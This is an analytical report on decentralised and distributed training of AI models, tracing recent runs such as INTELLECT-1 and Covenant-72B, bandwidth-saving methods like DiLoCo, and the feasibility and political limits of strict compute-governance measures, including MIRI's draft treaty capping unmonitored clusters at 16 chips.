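# Could draconian measures stop decentralised training of frontier AI models, and why are they politically out of reach?

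## What decentralised training is and why it troubles regulators

Decentralised training means building an AI model on computers that many people or firms contribute over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge. It matters to governments because most plans for regulating frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, assume that one company trains the model in one enormous building full of chips.

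A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them. Chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the text, adjust every parameter slightly to improve the prediction, and repeat with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP (floating-point operations). Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. Because several makes of chip are in use, analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100.

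### Why large data centres suit regulators

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and computing power ("compute") that it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for it. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. A big cluster of chips is hard to hide, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Owners can deny others access to their chips, and inspectors can count them, which lets lawmakers set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP or chips above which a rule applies. The supply of chips also depends on very few companies. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

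The data centres have since become much larger, and outsiders can watch them grow. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks them through satellite images and building permits. In November 2026 its database covered 99 sites, the largest of which, Colossus 2 in Memphis, held almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends onto roofs and around the walls. TechSpot explains that Epoch's analysts can count the cooling units in the satellite images and use them to estimate a site's power. Epoch AI also calculated that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

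This picture has gaps. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites in the database in September 2026 accounted for an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The rest is not necessarily hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them, and could probably trace much of the remainder. That would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, a small share of the total but still a great deal of computing power.

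Sastry and colleagues warned in a footnote to their 2024 paper that data centres might become harder to detect if training spread across many sites or moved to lower-quality chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, called the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile".

### Distributed and decentralised training

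*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes distinguishing two developments that writers on AI policy often call by the same name. In distributed training, a single operator trains one model at several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Operators do this mainly because it is easier to find power for several medium-sized data centres than for one gigantic one. In decentralised training, many parties contribute the computers and no central body coordinates them.

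Training without a coordinator is still mostly an aim. Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that had become fully decentralised, but they describe how one would work. In a peer-to-peer network, the nodes (each a self-contained group of chips taking part in the run) would allocate the work among themselves and use cryptographic proofs to check that each had done its share. Newcomers could join without anyone's approval, and if a node failed, the others would reorganise and carry on.

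Distributed training is still run by a company, which a regulator can find and hold legally responsible. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on compute governance, considered fears for regulation overstated for this reason. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together, and that a government can track those companies' chip purchases. The argument seems right about distributed training, which is mostly what the article discusses despite its title. It is less reassuring about a network that has no owner, although such a network would still have to get its chips from somewhere.

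Three kinds of actor might have reason to train models across many small sites, and a measure that stops one may not affect the others.

In an open network, volunteers or paid contributors, mostly strangers, lend their chips to a shared training run. The network can hardly be secret, because it has to recruit, but it is protected by the fact that no single contributor matters much. In a fully peer-to-peer version, no one could halt the run, which people in the field call the "no off-switch" problem.

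A company with money and skilled staff may want to hide a training run larger than the rules allow. The obvious way is to split the run into smaller workloads at different cloud providers, so that no provider sees anything above the threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. The providers might notice if they pooled their records of who exchanges how much data with whom. But the company can delay its exchanges to blur the pattern, and arrangements for sharing such records are at an early stage.

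A state has no domestic regulator to fear, so if it hides its training, it hides it from other states. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that governments may keep large numbers of chips in military data centres that they will not open to foreign inspectors, and that a government expecting a global ban might stockpile chips beforehand. States can also lay their own cable. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* describes a state-backed research network that links 40 Chinese cities. A government with such a network has little need for home internet connections. It may not need small sites either, since *How to Catch a GPU* judges a secret facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal but does not rule one out.

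### How low-communication training works

Traffic between nodes slows training across long distances. In the usual method, data parallelism, every node holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After each batch, the nodes exchange and average their adjustments so the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre, special cables make this quick. In an example of training over the internet from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the exchange takes 60, so the chips do useful work about 6% of the time.

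Low-communication training lets the copies diverge for a while before reconciling them. The best-known method comes from the Google DeepMind paper *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication". With the compression that the same group added later, one round works as follows.

1. Every node starts from the same copy of the model, with parameters θ.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for H steps on its own data. In the main experiment H was 500. Node i finishes with slightly different parameters, θᵢ.
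3. Each node works out its total change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and compresses it. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, cut each number in the change from 32 bits to 4, which is enough to record its sign and its rough size.
4. The k nodes average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A separate "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update θ, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every node receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

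This worked well in the 2023 experiments, even though each node spent 500 steps improving a model that the others were changing in different ways. With eight nodes and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing, and communicated 500 times less. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. However, the largest model in those experiments had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and the largest in the 2025 tests had 4 billion.

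Where the averaging happens also matters to regulators, because an authority could find and switch off a central server. Nodes can send their changes to such a server or directly to each other. Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), still uses a central synchroniser, but nodes no longer wait for each other. The synchroniser merges whatever updates have arrived once a minimum number of nodes have reported, and slow or broken nodes catch up later. The resulting models perform about as well as those from ordinary training. This design suits a company with several data centres. An open network could use the same method to tolerate unreliable nodes, but it would have a single point of failure unless it replaced the synchroniser.

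The last stage of building a modern model, reinforcement learning, needs even less traffic. The model attempts problems and learns from scored attempts, and it may generate a thousand outputs for each parameter update. Contributors can send in the attempts and scores without exchanging parameter changes. Kryś and colleagues expect this to let people contribute with consumer hardware.

### From 5,000 years to 15 months

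A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how much the method changes. Take a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. An ordinary exchange moves 32 bits for each parameter, once out and once back:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

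DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of about 63 million, which required about 235,000 updates to the model. Ordinary training requires an exchange after every update, so at 8 days per exchange, the exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

If the nodes exchange changes only once every 500 steps, the 235,000 exchanges become 470, and the total communication time drops to about 10 years. Compressing each number from 32 bits to 4 makes each exchange 8 times shorter, so each takes one day. The whole run then needs about 470 days of communication, or roughly 15 months.

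This calculation ignores losses in quality. Epoch AI notes that going from one node to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held, a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as many FLOP as a data centre to reach the same result. The calculation also multiplies two savings that researchers measured on far smaller models. And it leaves out memory. At 32 bits per parameter, the model alone fills about 2.7 terabytes, so each node would need a data centre's hardware, even though the calculation assumes a household internet connection. Some projects get around this by splitting the model itself between nodes, which creates a different kind of traffic.

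But 60 megabits a second is a harsh assumption for anyone except a volunteer at home. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues of models with up to 100 billion parameters, the streaming version of DiLoCo kept chips busy 95% of the time over links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300. A company training in secret could rent space in a few small data centres and buy links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second. Bandwidth used to rule out frontier training over the internet, but it now looks more like an expense.

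### Draconian measures and the Overton window

If small sites with modest connections can together do the work of a large one, a regulator who wants to keep control has to watch smaller sites. Barnett lists some ways to do this, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies. Most of these measures affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues had recommended excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy, but that advice is hard to follow once small sites can jointly train a frontier model.

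Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would take total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. It goes too far for now, because a government can learn a lot from watching a hundred large sites, but it becomes more plausible as training spreads.

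In this report, a measure is draconian if it heavily restricts many people who train no frontier model, or if it relies on intrusive surveillance or force. Making everyone with a few powerful GPUs hand them over would be draconian, but a strict licensing requirement for the dozen companies with frontier-scale data centres would not. Calling a measure draconian leaves open whether the danger justifies it.

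An effective measure is of little use if no government will adopt it. The range of policies a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme is usually called the Overton window. According to Mackinac Center (2025), Joseph Overton, a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, came up with the idea in the mid-1990s to show potential donors how an organisation that casts no votes could still influence policy. Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line, from least government interference to most, and marked the stretch that politicians could safely support. Overton called this the Window of Political Possibilities, and colleagues renamed it after Overton's death in 2003.

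The Mackinac Center describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders". They work out which policies fall inside the Overton window and generally support those, because voters punish politicians who stray outside it. In rare cases a politician shifts the window by backing a policy outside it, but it mostly moves because public values change. This usually happens slowly, though events can also reshape opinion. The centre's example is drunk driving in the United States, which the public once treated leniently. Campaigners began working to change this in 1980, and over decades they won the tough penalties that every state now has.

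A think tank that exists to change public opinion has an obvious interest in this theory. Under the theory, the only way to measure where the window's edges are is to see what politicians will support. It also assumes that politicians fear losing elections, so it applies poorly to states without competitive elections. Still, it does not rule out severe measures. The Mackinac Center itself uses Prohibition to illustrate how the window moves. The United States once banned the sale of alcohol by federal law, and today almost no politician would propose doing so.

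## How large decentralised training runs have become

The largest decentralised training run to date used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the largest known data centre run. It produced a model about as good as the open models of 2023. Every large decentralised project so far has relied on some central machine or service.

Most of the sizes below come from a standard rule of thumb, FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token of training text requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

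### From 10 billion parameters to 72 billion

Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds decentralised training networks, trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in autumn 2024. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty companies and individuals lent servers on three continents, each with eight H100s (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). At most 14 servers took part at once. Each trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates with the others, which took about 8 minutes when the network spanned the globe. The run continued through most departures, but when four of twelve servers dropped out together, the team restarted from a saved copy.

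INTELLECT-1 was a weak model even for its size. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where guessing would score 25%. Meta's LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model trained on the same amount of text, scored 46.9%. But Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about level with a small Alibaba coding model that used a similar amount of computing at around the same time.

The largest decentralised training run is now Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect approved INTELLECT-1's contributors in advance, whereas anyone with the hardware could join this run through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for contributing to AI projects. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports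 at least 70 participants over the whole run, though an average of only 17 contributed to each update.

Each participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips more than twice as powerful as the H100. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour and that almost no one can join on those terms. But an ordinary fast internet connection was enough. With downloads capped at 500 megabits a second and uploads at 110, the machines trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94% of their time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 83%.

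Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, including two of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned from different data, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of decentralisation. The scores still show that a network of strangers can produce a competent model. But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 and might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

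A large run can also produce a weak model. Nous Research, another start-up, used its Psyche network to train a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, on 1.2 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of the model, which scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

Covenant-72B still appears to hold the record at the end of 2026, though two later projects have surpassed it in other respects. Macrocosmos, a company that also works on Bittensor, announced Orion-100B in mid-2026. The model has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so the run took only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Cruz calls the run a test of the system. It used 48 older GPUs in five American data centres, and outsiders could not join.

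Pluralis Research sought contributors with ordinary hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run got 63% as much training out of its hardware as a cluster of H100s would have. An earlier Pluralis run used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs for a slightly smaller model.

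| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 approved contributors |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, open to anyone |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | Macrocosmos, using rented GPUs |
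| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, plus Pluralis's own |

According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Covenant AI left the Bittensor network in April 2026, dismissing its decentralisation as "theatre", and the project's successors aimed to train a trillion-parameter model. They have since released Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model the size of INTELLECT-1. In June, the trade site TAO Daily reported that they were working on one with 24 billion parameters.

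### Reinforcement learning over a network

The runs above were all pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025 Prime Intellect tried spreading a later stage, reinforcement learning, over a network. It started from QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already trained and released, and aimed to improve its mathematics and programming. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work was divided, as follows.

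1. Relay servers sent the current model, a 62-gigabyte file, to the contributors. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. Contributors' machines used it to attempt problems with checkable answers, 16 attempts at each of 256 problems per round.
3. Prime Intellect's validators checked that the contributors had really used the right model. This was much quicker than redoing the work.
4. A cluster that Prime Intellect trusted updated the model using the scored attempts, and the next round began.

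Contributors could keep working while they waited for a new version of the model. In a test on a much smaller model, attempts from versions up to four steps out of date were as useful as fresh ones. The contributors did about four times as much computing as the central cluster. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in this network, more than in any of the pre-training runs above except the earlier Pluralis run.

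The gains were small. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while its score on a test of following instructions fell by about two points. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which had already undergone a lot of reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that the division of labour works, but provides little evidence of how much ability a network could add to a model. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

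### What stayed central

These projects were all far from the leaderless network that worries regulators most. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect chose the participants, connected them through a single private network and kept a master record of which servers were online. For INTELLECT-2, it also ran the computers that handed out tasks, and a trusted cluster made every change to the model.

Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but a validator chose which participants' updates to use. In each round, it tested whether some of the submitted updates improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It combined these results with quick checks on every participant and a ranking from earlier rounds, then selected the submissions with the best scores. Participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company. According to Templar, the project's own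 team, the validator with the most money at stake (or the most trusted one) also kept the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. The team did the final fine-tuning offline.

Avraham and colleagues say that their run "was not decentralized". A single Pluralis server, the Authorizer, admitted every machine and assigned it a part of the model. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the updates, because a contributor who dropped out halfway through a round would have spoiled it for everyone else.

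All these teams would like to remove the central parts, and Pluralis and Prime Intellect say so in their reports. For now, a government that wanted to stop such a run would know whom to contact. It is unclear how long that will last, since the central machines are there mostly for reliability and convenience and do only a small part of the computing in pre-training.

### The gap with the frontier

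In December 2025 Epoch AI published the most careful analysis so far of how large such runs could become. The biggest had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training was growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year, and the time to close it would be:

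years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap would close in five years. Epoch AI estimated five and a half, which implies a gap closer to 2,000-fold. Either way, the trend lines for decentralised and frontier training meet around 2031.

A year later, the same calculation looks worse for the decentralised networks. The size of the largest frontier run is uncertain because leading companies rarely say how much computing they use. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, a gap that would take five more years to close, until the end of 2031. But somebody has probably trained a larger model since Grok 4. If the frontier had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

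The data centres could support a figure of that order. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the roughly three months that GPT-4 took to train, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a three-month run on Colossus 2 could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the frontier is at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap between frontier and decentralised runs is a factor of about 10,000, and decentralised networks would catch up in 2033.

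The growth rate is even less certain. Covenant-72B came out less than 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and was eight times larger, which implies about fivefold growth a year. Frontier training runs are growing at the same rate, so the gap would not close if both rates held. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change the estimate. But a return to twentyfold annual growth would require finishing a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2027.

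Finding enough chips is a harder problem for large decentralised runs than bandwidth, which Epoch AI does not expect to be the obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods of saving bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression alone would have allowed a run with about 64 times more computing over the same connections. Many of the available methods are untested at large scale or in combination, but Epoch AI thinks enough of them exist to make a frontier-sized run technically feasible. Covenant-72B, which was under way when Epoch AI made this assessment, supports this view.

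Covenant AI's network was the largest that Epoch AI found, with a throughput of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. That figure may be an overestimate, because the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that a single site, Fairwater Atlanta, has a throughput of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that rate, it could do all the arithmetic used to train Covenant-72B in less than half an hour.

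To judge how far such networks might grow, Epoch AI looked at two that had become very large. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers put together at the time. A training network of that size, running for 100 days, would do:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

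That is about the size of GPT-4's training run, and a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's.

The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment. Their machines are useless for AI, but the same sum spent on AI chips would buy roughly a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would have been a frontier run in December 2025. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it passed that size in the second half of 2026.

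Taking the two cases together, Epoch AI concluded that training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that their fast growth might last another three to six years. It still thought they were unlikely to match the computing power used for frontier training this decade. That conclusion looks sound, and the growth of the largest data centres over the past year has strengthened it. The largest in December 2025 held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now holds almost five times as many.

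### Could paid networks outgrow the companies?

Some of the people building these networks expect them to grow much larger. Alexander Long of Pluralis argued in 2024 that a network that pays its contributors could gather far more computing power than any single company. Prime Intellect's report on INTELLECT-1 makes the same case by pointing to Bitcoin, which grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, without anyone planning it, because mining paid. Both companies have an interest in this argument being true, but Bitcoin did grow this way.

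Pluralis's method also removes one limit on model size. In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant held the whole model, so a bigger model needed bigger machines. Pluralis and Macrocosmos split the model into a chain of stages and give each machine one stage, so a single GPU can take part. Avraham and colleagues point out that training this way gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data sent to the next stage but quadruples the computing inside the layer, so machines spend relatively less time waiting for the network.

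The weak point of decentralised training is funding. Bitcoin's software rewards miners with new coins, whereas a training network has to earn money from the model it produces. Pluralis hopes to solve this by ensuring that no contributor ever holds the complete model, so that the network can charge for the model's use and share the proceeds. It is unclear whether customers would pay enough. At $50 an hour for each machine, the computing for Covenant-72B would have cost about $2 million. A run a thousand times larger would cost about $2 billion at the same prices, and the resulting model would have to compete with models from companies that already own the best data centres.

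It is also unclear whether networks are cheap. Cruz argues that they could be, since Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed of a conventional cluster on old chips that rent for $1.25 an hour, but that test lasted two days. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, found promising results for models of a few billion parameters but no clear measurements of how costs change as models and networks grow.

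However, Heim and Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model. Anyone else would have to spend millions or billions on new sites. They added that cloud companies already collect data on how much computing each client uses, so they would notice a very large customer. The article also claims that a secret developer would have to lay huge amounts of fibre-optic cable between sites, which would be easy to spot. Covenant-72B has weakened that last point, since its participants needed only a good commercial internet connection.

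The point about ownership has held up better. Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies do not use most of the world's AI chips, so a network could try to rent many of the others. But the largest owners are the big cloud companies, which Heim and Pilz want governments to watch. Epoch AI also expects the top developers' share to grow, which would leave less for everyone else. On pre-training, then, Heim and Pilz have a stronger argument than Long. A network could outgrow a single company only by outbidding it for chips, and none has yet raised nearly enough money to do that.

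Reinforcement learning may weaken their position, because most of the computing can consist of separate attempts at problems, as in INTELLECT-2. This work needs no large site or special cables, and for smaller models it can run on consumer GPUs, which millions of people own. To a cloud company, it would look much like a customer using a chatbot. Only the cluster that updates the model resembles traditional training, and in INTELLECT-2 it did about a fifth of the computing. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to shrink as problems get harder, because a model then needs many more attempts to find a few worth learning from.

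Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* likewise predicts that much of the computing in very large future runs will go into such attempts and into generating artificial training data, both of which are easier to spread out than pre-training. The paper is about a single company with several sites, but the reasoning also applies to an open network. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning was still poorly understood and its effects highly uncertain.

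Matching one large data centre still takes an enormous number of home GPUs, and someone has to supply a strong model to start from. The second requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because developers have released many capable models that anyone can download, and INTELLECT-2 started from one.

### Reaching a fixed level of danger

Whether networks will catch the frontier matters most to someone worried about who will build the most powerful AI, and for them the answer is reassuring, at least for this decade. A government may instead worry about a particular ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It then needs to know when a network can train a model with that ability, however far ahead the leading companies are by then.

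Decentralised training looks much more worrying when measured against a fixed target, which it could reach within a few years. If training runs start from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2026 and grow 20-fold a year, they reach the size of GPT-4's run in early 2028 and of Grok 4's in spring 2029. At 5-fold a year, the dates are spring 2029 and early 2031. A network the size of Folding@home would be enough for a run the size of GPT-4's, while one the size of Grok 4's would need 25 times as much compute.

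These dates account only for computing power. Network inefficiency would push them back, while algorithmic progress would bring them forward by steadily reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Comparing Covenant-72B with Llama 2 suggests that decentralised training lags about three years behind a good open model of the same size, and Llama 2 was itself well behind the frontier in 2023.

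Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres, regulation can only reach models that decentralised networks can't train. A ban on an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train might hold for years without regulating home computers. If the same ability took 10²⁵ FLOP, the ban would soon depend on finding and stopping decentralised runs like Covenant-72B.

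## A worldwide limit of sixteen high-end chips outside monitored sites

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would put any group of more than 16 high-end chips, anywhere in the world, under international supervision. MIRI, which published Barnett's paper, argues that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards it until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

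*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the treaty with a commentary. The treaty mostly concerns chips, but it also restricts research and allows force as a last resort.

### How much training, and how many chips

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a five-hundredth of Grok 4's run and about a third of DeepSeek-V3's, so nobody could legally train a new frontier model. People could keep using existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

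Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, but smaller runs would not. The developer would have to disclose its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would have needed permission.

Scher and colleagues set the ban this low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The low figure also allows for delay, because MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect a year or two later, and the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three or more each year.

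To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Owners would therefore have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they have links of more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over any network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the fairly optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, they do:

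16 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that rate, an unregistered cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

MIRI's *Summary* describes 16 H100-equivalents as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Few individuals own that much. Owners would keep their chips under the treaty. Large data centres could generally stay where they are and accept inspectors. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to supervised buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. It might be more onerous for a firm that bought its own machines to keep its data in-house.

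The limit would apply to more people as chips improved. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a single eight-chip B200 server, the minimum for joining Covenant-72B, already exceeds it. Consumer hardware could also reach the limit. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so roughly 50 to 160 PCs in one building would equal 16 H100s. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware that people could repurpose for AI, so a university computer room might have to register. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition to an annex, where negotiators could exempt such places.

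So the limit would be draconian mainly for institutions. It would put foreign inspectors in thousands of workplaces that have never trained a frontier model, but most households wouldn't notice it.

### Finding the chips already sold

Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, Scher and colleagues reject plans to monitor only the new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Every owner of a covered cluster would have to report it. The authorities would then compare the reports with sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell, and investigate any discrepancies. They would begin with the largest sites, which hold most of the chips.

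| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for locating it | Most useful methods besides mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews with people who build and run data centres |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | Inspections, payments to owners, undercover operations |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Payments to owners, undercover operations, watching the black market |

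The payments would go to owners who sell their chips to the government or move them into a supervised building. Governments could also offer cheap electricity there.

This timetable comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty itself, which gives each country 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. The appendix is more realistic. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. An H100 draws 700 watts, so sixteen of them need about 11 kilowatts before cooling, too little for a satellite to detect. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

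Enforcing the limit would also get harder every year unless research stopped. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to one within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to look for setups as small as a handful of gaming PCs. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor consumer computers even if it were possible, which is one reason the treaty also restricts research.

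Some chips would certainly escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. A member of MIRI's team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain outside the system worldwide. That number should then fall as chips wear out, though MIRI has no good estimate of how fast.

### Tracking new chips and watching how people use them

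New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

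Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This threat would be much weaker if China stayed out, because China is developing its own supply chain.

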